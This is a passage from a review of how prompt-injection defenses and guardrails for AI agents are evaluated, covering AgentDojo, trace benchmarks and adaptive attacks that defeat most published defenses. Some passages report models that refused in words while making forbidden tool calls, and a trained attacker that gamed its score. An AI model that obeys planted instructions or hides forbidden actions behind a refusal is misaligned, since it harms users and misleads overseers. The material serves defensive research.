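Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% of attacks that get through. On this view, a guarantee is the only evidence that still counts when a new attack appears. A guarantee does have an advantage over a detection rate, since CaMeL's argument doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instructions and so applies equally to wording that nobody has tried. But the guarantee doesn't cover a new attack that uses a side channel, a wrong label or an unchecked route. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses under adaptive attack, but with a similar condition, that designs of this type resist reworded injections "whenever their policies are correctly specified."

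Writing correct policies is hard, and CaMeL's designers list the work of writing and maintaining them among its limitations. An LLM could write them, but Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept their meaning. Simple rules about tools may be easier to translate than planning problems, but a mistranslated rule could still pass every proof and permit the harm it was meant to prevent.

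The loss of utility depends heavily on the task. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but that benchmark suits it because only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the six such tasks it identified. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require replanning. CaMeL again completed none, with any of the four models in the main comparison, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53%. CaMeL's attack success rate was also 0%, but this is of little value when the agent completes no tasks. CaMeL is secure because it writes its program before the agent reads anything, but this also means the program cannot include a step that only later turns out to be necessary.

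The objection about utility is therefore strongest for general-purpose assistants. For an agent that only pays bills to a fixed list of payees, the policy is short and a developer can test whether every payment passes through it. A guarantee is then better evidence of protection against injection than any detection rate. General-purpose agents need more freedom, and Progent provides some by letting an LLM revise the rules. That gives up part of the guarantee, so the design needs adaptive testing, as any detector does. Even with this freedom, Progent with GPT-4o completed only 7% of the tasks in *AgentDyn*.

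## Tests on simulated and recorded traces

Unlike CaMeL, a detector has no guarantee that follows from its design, so its designers have to measure how often it is right. The easiest way is a trace test, during which no agent runs. Researchers write or collect traces, label each one safe or unsafe, and have the detector classify them.

### How researchers build the traces

Some traces come from logs. R-Judge, an older benchmark, consists of 564 records of agent interactions. But real traces are expensive to collect, often contain private data, and rarely include serious harm. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a script that replays ordinary recorded tool calls and inserts unsafe arguments.

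Larger collections are often synthetic. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, built 1,000 traces as follows:

1. A planner picks a source of risk (such as a poisoned web page), a way for the agent to fail, a resulting harm and some tools, and turns them into an outline.
2. Qwen3-235B, an LLM from Alibaba, writes the user's request, the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. The tools never run, so their results are invented too.
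3. The same outline produces an unsafe version and a safe one, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly.
4. Code checks that the tool calls are valid, and an LLM removes implausible traces.
5. Five people review the whole set. They changed five of the safe/unsafe labels.

The finished set has 503 safe and 497 unsafe traces. In some, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. People rated the traces 4.09 out of 5 for realism, but the paper warns against assuming that deployed agents produce the same mix.

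ATBench labels whole traces rather than individual steps, so a guardrail gets full credit for flagging a trace even if the danger became visible only after the harmful action. In TS-Bench, the guardrail must judge the agent's next action, which is closer to what guardrails do in practice.

### What a fixed trace makes possible

Trace tests are easy to repeat, and they run every mechanism on exactly the same cases. They can also include dangerous actions far more often than ordinary work does, so synthetic cases are useful for testing rare harms. Anthropic's tests of auto mode, for example, included synthetic attempts to leak data.

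Error rates on the set are exact, although papers don't always report the useful ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score on ATBench, 76.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged traces that are unsafe. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 also flagged about 199 of the 503 safe traces, a false positive rate of 40%. A guardrail that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 66.4%, so scores in the sixties and seventies are much less impressive than they look.

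Fixed traces also allow controlled experiments. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and showed judge models two versions of each. The versions differed only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from a tool's output, and only the user could authorize the call. A 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. This ability would be hard to isolate in a live test, because the agent's behavior would also vary.

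### What happens after a block

A recorded trace stays the same whatever the guardrail decides. Suppose two agents behave identically until a guardrail blocks them, after which one stops and the other tries a different harmful action. Traces recorded without blocking would be the same for both. Ray proves that no analysis of such traces and their scores can reliably determine how well a guardrail would protect an agent.

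A judge's performance on a static test may not predict how well it protects a live agent. In Ray's static test of 23 judges on AgentDojo, none was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B at separating user tasks from attackers' goals. Ray then used Gemma to block a live agent's tool calls in two AgentDojo environments, at three thresholds, but none significantly reduced successful attacks. In the banking environment, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs. The agent's reaction to blocked calls may explain only part of this difference, because the static test used one-sentence instructions and the live test used actual tool calls.

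Like any fixed set of attacks, trace tests also omit an attacker who adjusts after a refusal.

### Public prompts and new ones

A good score on one fixed set of prompts may not carry over even to another fixed set. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 single prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The table shows four of the models. Its last column is calculated from Young's figures, as explained below.

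| | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mix of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 46 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26 | 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 7 | 5 |

About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last column shows this effect, estimated from each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. The effect accounts for nearly all of Llama Guard's drop but almost none of Qwen3Guard's, because Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

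Qwen3Guard may have done worse on Young's new prompts than on the public ones because its training data contained the public prompts or close copies of them. Young acknowledges that the data cannot prove this contamination. The new prompts may also have been harder, since they often present the request as research or corporate work, while many of the public ones ask bluntly for something harmful. Some public prompts were hard too, and the ten models together misjudged 57% of one public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A set of new but blunt prompts would help separate the two explanations, because a contaminated guardrail should do poorly on those as well.

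Some of the new labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a hard prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail should arguably allow it.

Young tested guardrails on only 145 new prompts and gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, which is small enough to establish Qwen3Guard's drop but too large to rank the better models. Young suggests judging guardrails mainly by how little their scores drop from public to new prompts, which would favor Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. But the larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B scored 46.9% on the new prompts, within the margin of error of the smaller model's score, and 84.8% on the public ones. The smaller model dropped less mainly because its score on the public prompts was lower to begin with.

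Trace benchmarks show similar drops. AgentDoG, a guardrail trained on traces, correctly classified 91.8% of R-Judge traces but only 64.0% of ATBench traces. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, fell from 90.8% to 69.0%, so much of AgentDoG's drop is probably because ATBench's traces are longer and harder.

### From harmful words to harmful actions

Many guardrails began as conversation filters, but an agent's harmful action may contain no harmful words. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations in a set of 60 tool calls that Ray compiled, but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. The false positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

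Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match the actions an agent shouldn't take. The evidence for this is limited. AgentDojo has 35 such goals, so the 54% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 70%. Llama Guard was also given each goal as a bare instruction, which often didn't show who was making the request. A request to send money, for example, is harmful only if the wrong person makes it. On ATBench, where it was given the full trace, Llama Guard 3 did far worse, catching only 3.8% of the unsafe traces.

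*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which Ray cites, studied the same mismatch in the models themselves. It ran six models 17,420 times with simulated tools, mostly on requests for restricted data or actions, and used fixed rules to score the final message and the tool calls separately. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, models refused in words but made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful requests under that prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

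Some of these models may have retrieved the data first and then declined to share it, since the refusal score covers only the last message. In that case, a filter that read only that message would have missed the forbidden access. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, reports a similar contrast. Two models followed every rule of a simulated payment system when they could only write text, but their violation rates reached 85% once they had tools. Both studies support testing guardrails on tool calls, though neither measures how well a guardrail classifies them.

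Even a guardrail trained on tool calls may be sensitive to their format. Most trace datasets store an action as a tool name and a list of arguments, while coding agents often write shell commands. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used code to rewrite the actions in TS-Bench as shell commands without changing their meaning or labels. On the AgentDojo steps, the false positive rates of four of the five specialized guardrails rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked 7.8% of harmless actions in the original format and 29% when they were written as shell commands.

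The fifth specialized guardrail, StepGuard, barely changed, as did large general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 5. TS-Guard is the clearest case of the four unstable guardrails, because the other three were built to judge whole traces or plans and already did poorly on single steps. A short parser that converts the commands back to the original format removes the problem, but only for commands as regular as the ones in the test.

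### What retraining and a second model recover

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the dependence on format through training in *UniGuard*. They presented each of 1,000 publicly available safety cases in up to five forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's trace. They then retrained a small version of Qwen3Guard to classify every form and to represent different forms of the same case similarly. Its average F1 on three unfamiliar benchmarks rose by 45 points, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

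On ATBench, F1 rose from 9.83% to 66.40%. A guardrail that flags every ATBench trace would also score 66.40%. The match may be a coincidence, but without a false positive rate, readers can't tell whether the retrained model learned to recognize unsafe traces or only to flag traces much more often. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the improvement extends to new kinds of harm or new tools.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds a second model that predicts whether each of a guardrail's verdicts is right, without changing the guardrail itself. It is meant for services whose operators may not read users' inputs. The researchers used 13 labeled datasets. They trained the second model on 12 and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each dataset. This is a stricter test than setting aside random examples from every dataset, because the second model can't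 benefit from having learned the test dataset's style.

The three guardrails were right in 58% to 69% of cases. The best second model for checking their verdicts was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. For the weakest guardrail, reversing the verdicts that GPT-5.4 rejected would have raised accuracy from 58% to 84%. For the other two, the best gains were 11 and 14 points. The baseline was to trust every verdict, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better judge than a small guardrail. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every input might do just as well using it as the guardrail.

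Cheaper second models could still identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The best of them had to set aside 48% to 62.5% of all verdicts for another check to reduce the error rate among accepted verdicts to 15%. The models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of at least 20 points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts, but not for estimating how accurate a guardrail is in use.

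### When the generator and the judge share a mistake

These scores all depend on the labels, and LLMs now often write the traces, check the labels and act as the guardrail. In an invented example, no model in a certain family recognizes that a public link to one file exposes the whole folder. A model from the family writes 200 traces, labeling 100 unsafe and 100 safe. In ten of the traces labeled safe, the agent shares a file by public link and exposes private documents in the same folder. A second model from the family checks the labels and approves all 200.

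Researchers then test two guardrails. Guardrail A belongs to the same family and allows the links, while Guardrail B blocks them. Both catch 95 of the 100 traces labeled unsafe, and neither makes any other errors.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, test labels | 5 of 100 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| False positive rate, test labels | 0 of 100 (0%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
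| False negative rate, correct labels | 15 of 110 (13.6%) | 5 of 110 (4.5%) |
| False positive rate, correct labels | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |

The test ranks the worse guardrail first. The generator's labels all match the judge's, but this is no evidence that the labels are right, because both miss the same cases. More traces from the same generator would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

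Qwen3-235B wrote the traces in ATBench but classified only 59.2% of them correctly. When writing, it had instructions about what should go wrong, but as a judge it had to find the problem itself. The low score is some evidence that the benchmark doesn't favor the model that generated it, though the labels could still be wrong. The five reviewers corrected existing labels, which makes a shared mistake easier to overlook than labeling from scratch would. UniGuard's result needs particular care because UniGuard is a Qwen model tested on traces that another Qwen model wrote.

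Using judges from different companies may not be enough. When Ray compared judges from seven vendors, they agreed with one another more than with AgentDojo's labels. The judges may make the same mistakes, or the labels may depend on who gave the instruction, information the judges didn't have.

Fixed rules avoid LLM judges, but they can be circular too. Cartagena and Teixeira used the same rules to block tool calls and to decide which calls counted as forbidden, so their test could not reveal harmful calls that the rules missed. A better check is to have people label a sample without seeing the existing answers, and to report how often they agree with the judge.

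## Tests on public benchmarks with fixed attacks

Some public benchmarks run a live agent instead of replaying a trace. The agent can respond when a mechanism blocks it, and ordinary code can inspect the outcome, so the score doesn't depend on an LLM judge. The attacks are usually static, meaning testers fix them before choosing a defense and don't adapt them to it. AgentDojo is the best-known benchmark of this kind.

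### How AgentDojo scores a run

Each of AgentDojo's four environments contains invented data and working tools. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired each task with every goal in the same environment. One banking task asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. With an attack, the run goes as follows:

1. AgentDojo plants an instruction in the bill. The attacker wants a small payment that also reveals a private detail from the user's transaction history.
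2. The agent calls the file tool, which returns the bill with the planted instruction.
3. The mechanism under test can remove the instruction now, or wait and judge the agent's next tool call.
4. The agent keeps calling tools until it considers the task finished. Any payment it makes appears in the simulated account.
5. One function compares the account before and after the run to check whether the agent paid the bill. Another checks whether the attacker received the payment with the required detail.

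The agent may make both payments, so an attack can succeed even when the user gets what they asked for.

Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than an LLM judge to score results because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. But code gives no credit for partial success. One attacker goal in the travel environment required both an expensive hotel booking and a leak of personal data. GPT-4o never did both, although it often did one. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed score that also counts attempts with wrong or missing details.

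The same paper gives another reason to check what produced a score of 0%. No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent had often put off payments because the instructions were vague, which isn't the same as resisting injection. The main tests used a prompt that told the agent to act without asking for clarification.

Papers also need to state which version of a benchmark they used. The original AgentDojo had 629 pairs of a task and an attacker goal. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all of the added pairs are in the workspace environment, which now has 560 pairs and is where attacks succeed least often. In one set of runs with undefended GPT-4o, the average of the four environments' attack success rates was 34%, but weighting the environments by their number of pairs would give about 23%.

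### Three other benchmarks

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests only a small part of an agent's run. It gives the agent a prepared tool result that contains an attacker's instruction and records what the agent does next. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, and an attack on GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of them. InjecAgent can't measure utility because it has no environment in which the agent could finish the user's task.

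*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack, including poisoned memory, across ten scenarios and over 400 tools. In its threat model, attackers can add tools to the agent's toolkit, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses them.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how well customer-service agents do their job. An LLM plays the customer, and code compares the final database with the correct one. The benchmark includes no attacks, so anyone testing a defense on it has to add some.

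### A simple filter on all four

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran their firewall on all four benchmarks. The main results are for its Sanitizer, an LLM that cleans tool results and needs only a short prompt. For τ-bench, they added data-stealing attacks from DoomArena, a framework that several of them helped write. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Sanitizer | Benign utility, no defense | Benign utility, Sanitizer |
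|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% | 83.02% | 74.09% |
| τ-bench | 56.09% | 0.00% | 51.73% | 59.09% |
| InjecAgent, basic attack | 8.30% | 0.30% | Not measured | Not measured |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attack | 3.80% | 0.00% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.50% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |

The paper's abstract describes this as "perfect security with high utility across all four public benchmarks." That is accurate for AgentDojo and τ-bench and nearly so for InjecAgent, but on Agent Security Bench about one attack in six still succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to harmless attacker tools. The Sanitizer doesn't remove instructions to use these tools because they are harmless, but the benchmark counts any use as a successful attack. This is a reasonable defense of the Sanitizer, but the abstract's claim is still incorrect.

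The results are still impressive for such a simple mechanism, especially on τ-bench. A standard injection detector also reached 0% attack success there, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks with it. On InjecAgent, GPT-4o resisted most attacks without a defense, so the Sanitizer had little to prevent. Llama 3.3 70B is a better test because the basic attack succeeded 69.3% of the time without a defense. The Sanitizer reduced that to 3.0%.

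The Sanitizer's effect on ordinary tasks is less clear. Its benign utility on AgentDojo is 74.09% in the main table but 67.68% in an appendix table for what appears to be the same test, so the loss is either 9 or 15 percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer and attributed only two to removed content. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed but made a mistake. Since it made these mistakes less often without the Sanitizer, the rewriting may still have contributed.

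### The comparison with CaMeL, Melon and PromptArmor

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the Sanitizer offers the best balance of security and utility on AgentDojo. They compare it with CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program in advance; Melon, which re-executes the agent's steps to detect injections; and PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to find injections and then deletes them.

| Defense, with GPT-4o | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Origin of the figures |
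|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% | Own tests |
| CaMeL | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0.00% | Copied |
| PromptArmor | Not given | 68.68% | 0.47% | Copied |
| Melon | 68.04% | 32.91% | 0.95% | Copied |
| Melon-Aug, a variant | 76.29% | 52.46% | 1.27% | Copied |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied all the figures for competing defenses from other publications because they couldn't fully reproduce those results. They mark the copied rows, which is good practice, but the rows may still differ in the version of GPT-4o, the number of cases or the exact attack, so differences of about one point in attack success are meaningless. The utility figures are also unreliable. CaMeL's utility is 53.60% in the table, compared with 77% in its designers' headline result. With the higher figure, CaMeL would appear to lose less utility than the Sanitizer. The two figures may come from different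 models, but readers can't adjust for that from the table.

Some of the unmarked rows also seem to be copies. For the undefended agent and four simpler defenses, utility under attack matches, to two decimal places, the figures that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Those figures came from the 629-case version of the benchmark, while the Sanitizer was tested on 949 cases.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves to compare speed. On attacked tasks in two environments, the Sanitizer took 3,348 seconds and CaMeL took 8,417. But compared with no defense, the Sanitizer raised the running time for all attacked tasks from 5,918 to 20,811 seconds.

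### Flaws in the benchmarks and the effect of repairing them

The most useful part of the study may be its account of flaws in the tests. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted instruction replaced data that the agent needed. In the bill example, it overwrote the amount and the payee's account number, so even an agent that resisted the attack could not have paid the bill. The repaired version keeps the bill intact and adds the instruction below it.

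Bhagwatkar and colleagues also loosened some of the scoring. In one task, the agent has to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The original check required exactly one new message in Alice's inbox, so an agent that sent the summary but also sent her a link, as the attacker wanted, failed the user's task. Under the repaired check, that agent passes the user's task.

With both changes, an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The study reports an improvement of more than 18%, which is the relative change; the absolute change is 11 percentage points. Restoring the missing data is clearly right, but the change in scoring is debatable, because a malicious link in Alice's inbox is the kind of side effect that AgentDojo's original definition of utility under attack rules out. The study doesn't report how much of the rise came from each change.

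The repair to Agent Security Bench had a larger effect. In this benchmark, the agent plans its work and chooses tools for each step. The original version then added the attacker's tools to every step, even if the agent hadn't chosen them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this forced addition but left the attacker's tools in the toolkit, where the agent could still pick them. This keeps the original threat model, in which attackers can add tools to the toolkit but can't choose them on the agent's behalf.

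| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility under attack, no defense | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack, Sanitizer | 67.99% | 72.59% |
| AgentDojo, attack success, no defense | 34.22% | 34.32% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success, GPT-4o, no defense | 67.50% | 9.25% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success, GPT-4o, marked tool results | 73.58% | 9.92% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success, Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 62.58% | 52.92% |

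The AgentDojo rows use a different fixed attack from the main comparison, and this attack succeeds less often against the undefended agent. On the original version of the benchmark, the Sanitizer seemed to increase the share of tasks the agent finished under attack by 7 percentage points, but this gain almost disappears on the repaired version. The Sanitizer still stops the attacks, but its apparent benefit to the user's task came largely from the way the benchmark worked.

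For Agent Security Bench, the study reports that GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. However, 73.58% matches the appendix's result for an agent with a simple defense that marks tool results with special symbols, so the like-for-like fall for an undefended agent is from 67.50% to 9.25%. Either way, most of GPT-4o's apparent vulnerability came from the forced tools. This doesn't hold for Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate fell by only 10 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues mention that this model calls every available tool at every step, which would include the attacker's.

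That habit also gave Llama a perfect score for benign utility, because the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. The tools return fixed answers whatever the agent asks, and the order of the calls doesn't matter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers replace Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent with their repaired AgentDojo for security evaluations. The case against the original Agent Security Bench is strong, at least for attack success rates. InjecAgent can still expose a weak defense, but a paper that uses it needs a second test to measure utility.

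### What the tests leave out

AgentDojo's tasks are short, averaging 3.5 steps. They also contain few legitimate instructions from third parties, as Li and colleagues point out in their paper on AgentDyn. A filter can therefore delete every instruction it finds on AgentDojo with little loss of utility. A real checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores it can't finish the purchase. Each AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction, and two injection detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility on that benchmark to nearly zero.

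Results also depend on where the attack is placed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, with identical attack text either in a tool's result or in its description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the model that was safer in one position was more vulnerable in the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of attacks in tool results but 74.6% in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% in results and 6.8% in descriptions. These are extreme cases. For the median model, testing only tool results understated the higher of the two rates by just 1.4 points. Still, the Sanitizer examines only tool results, so its 0% doesn't show that it protects against attacks in descriptions.

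Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, checked which attacks the public benchmarks test. They sorted attacks from 932 papers into 507 types and placed these in a grid of 24 categories, each combining one of four aims (harmful text, control of tools, stolen information or disrupted service) with one of six techniques. They mapped six benchmarks onto the grid and found that at least 18 of the 24 categories had no standard test. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same two categories, which use indirect injection to control tools or steal information. The other four benchmarks concern jailbreaks.

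None of the six benchmarks includes attacks that disrupt a service, even though one published attack made models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. A company that pays for every token would want to know whether its guardrail stops this attack, and it can't learn that from an AgentDojo score.

The count of 18 makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Four of the untested categories contain no attack type from the 932 papers. Iyer and colleagues also didn't examine Agent Security Bench, whose memory and direct-injection attacks might fall into some of the others. The tested categories include about 80% of the 507 attack types, but most of those are jailbreaks. The two categories that AgentDojo and InjecAgent test contain only 45 types, or 9%. Those 45 are most of the 68 known ways to take control of an agent's tools, so the agent benchmarks concentrate on a sensible target.

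The grid is open to dispute because it lists no published attack that steals information through indirect injection, one of the two categories that AgentDojo and InjecAgent test.

### What a good score supports

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo supports the claim that a mechanism stops one known attack on the benchmark's tasks with the tested model. The benign utility figure shows how much the mechanism reduces the agent's performance on short office and banking tasks. Results depend heavily on the choice of attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four fixed wordings on the same GPT-4o agent, and success rates ranged from 3.66% to 57.7%. The strongest wording's success rate fell by about half when it addressed the model by the wrong name, so a tester who forgets to update the name may overrate a defense.

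All five benchmarks reviewed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) use template attacks that are not tailored to individual tasks. An attacker who can revise the wording may do much better. In the firewall study's own adaptive test, for example, the success rate of attacks against the Sanitizer in AgentDojo's chat environment rose from 0% to 30%.

A benchmark is saturated when good defenses all score so close to the limit that it can no longer rank them. AgentDojo is saturated for its standard attacks, which succeed less than 1.3% of the time against every defense in the comparison with CaMeL. Newer models leave defenses even less room to improve. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from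 89.5% to 54.4%. On a saturated benchmark, utility may be the only measure that still distinguishes good mechanisms from bad ones.

A poor score is still informative, because a mechanism that fails against a public attack from 2024 is unlikely to stop anyone who tries harder. AgentDojo exposed several failures early: one detector raised too many false alarms to be usable, and marking tool results with special symbols still let 42% of attacks through. Before such benchmarks existed, researchers could choose their own test cases, and those behind many of the proposals described earlier still do.

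Shared tests are also cheap to repeat. In 2024, a full run of AgentDojo's security cases on GPT-4o cost about $35. Because the code is public, Bhagwatkar and colleagues could find the faults, repair them and measure the effect of the repairs, which is rarely possible with a private test set.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a static benchmark would be of limited use, and they built AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defense.

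## Adaptive attacks and human red teams

Attackers can study a defense once it appears in a public product or a published paper, so security researchers assume that the adversary knows how the system works (Kerckhoffs's principle). Even a carefully optimized attack may not meet this standard. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers first optimized attacks against Gemini 2.0 with no defense, then measured how well the same attacks worked with various defenses in place. The paper calls this test non-adaptive because the attacks were not optimized against the defenses.

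Research on image classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. Adversarial examples are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Ma and colleagues recount that many defenses looked highly robust against fixed attacks until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks in 2018 and broke them. Later researchers ran adaptive tests on their own defenses, but the value of such a test depends on the attacker's skill, and in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 of those defenses as well.

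### What an adaptive test has to specify

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on what the attacker knows, how many tries and how much computing power they have, and what counts as success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about Melon, a defense that re-executes an agent's steps to detect injections. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, their automated attack succeeded in 95% of cases with full knowledge of Melon's paper and code, and still succeeded in 76% without any information about it.

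The number of tries can matter even more. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, tested LLM attackers against LLM defenders in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. Depending on the defender, attackers had won 0% to 1% of contests after one round and 7.9% to 16.8% after 15 rounds. The rates were still rising when the test stopped.

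Much of this increase comes from attackers learning from their earlier attempts. In a follow-up on three scenarios, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they had access to those attempts and none of 36 when they didn't, with 15 tries either way. In the main test, the defender started afresh each round, as an agent would if the attacker opened a new session for every attempt. In another follow-up, attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could see the earlier rounds.

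Jain and colleagues tested models that wrote text and had no tools. The closest thing to an added mechanism was a paragraph in the prompt that told the model to prefer the original task over later additions that contradicted it. This paragraph cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 in 270 contests. It eliminated successful attacks in two scenarios that relied on false authority, but made no difference in one where the attacker wanted a password.

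Researchers disagree about how much computing power attackers should get. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day, so they gave their attackers large budgets. Ma and colleagues wanted a test that other researchers had the resources to run, so AutoDojo allows only six rounds of revision.

A successful attack is hard to define. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, ask whether the person who wrote the text the agent acted on had the right to decide the outcome. A supplier may change the amount on its own bill, so paying the new amount does not count as a successful attack. A job applicant may list qualifications in a résumé but may not instruct the agent to hire them. Automated scoring can also mislead. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand because one of the attackers they trained had learned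 to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing about the defense.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model itself, four are detectors that classify text, and two depend on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The three that train the model are not runtime mechanisms, but developers can add the other nine without retraining anything.

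The study used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that make the attack more likely to succeed.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker LLM by rewarding it for progress against the defense.
- Search methods have an LLM repeatedly revise the most promising attempts so far.
- Human red-teamers write attacks themselves and adjust them after watching the agent respond.

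Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work against each defense. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses, and the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For example, an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

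To test agent defenses, they used 80 AgentDojo cases and allowed the search up to 800 queries per case. The table gives results for two of the four models.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
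| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Melon | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest case of a fixed attack missing a weakness. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defense, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. The GPT-5 Mini results are also more favorable to the defenses than the headline result. Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each lowered the search's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

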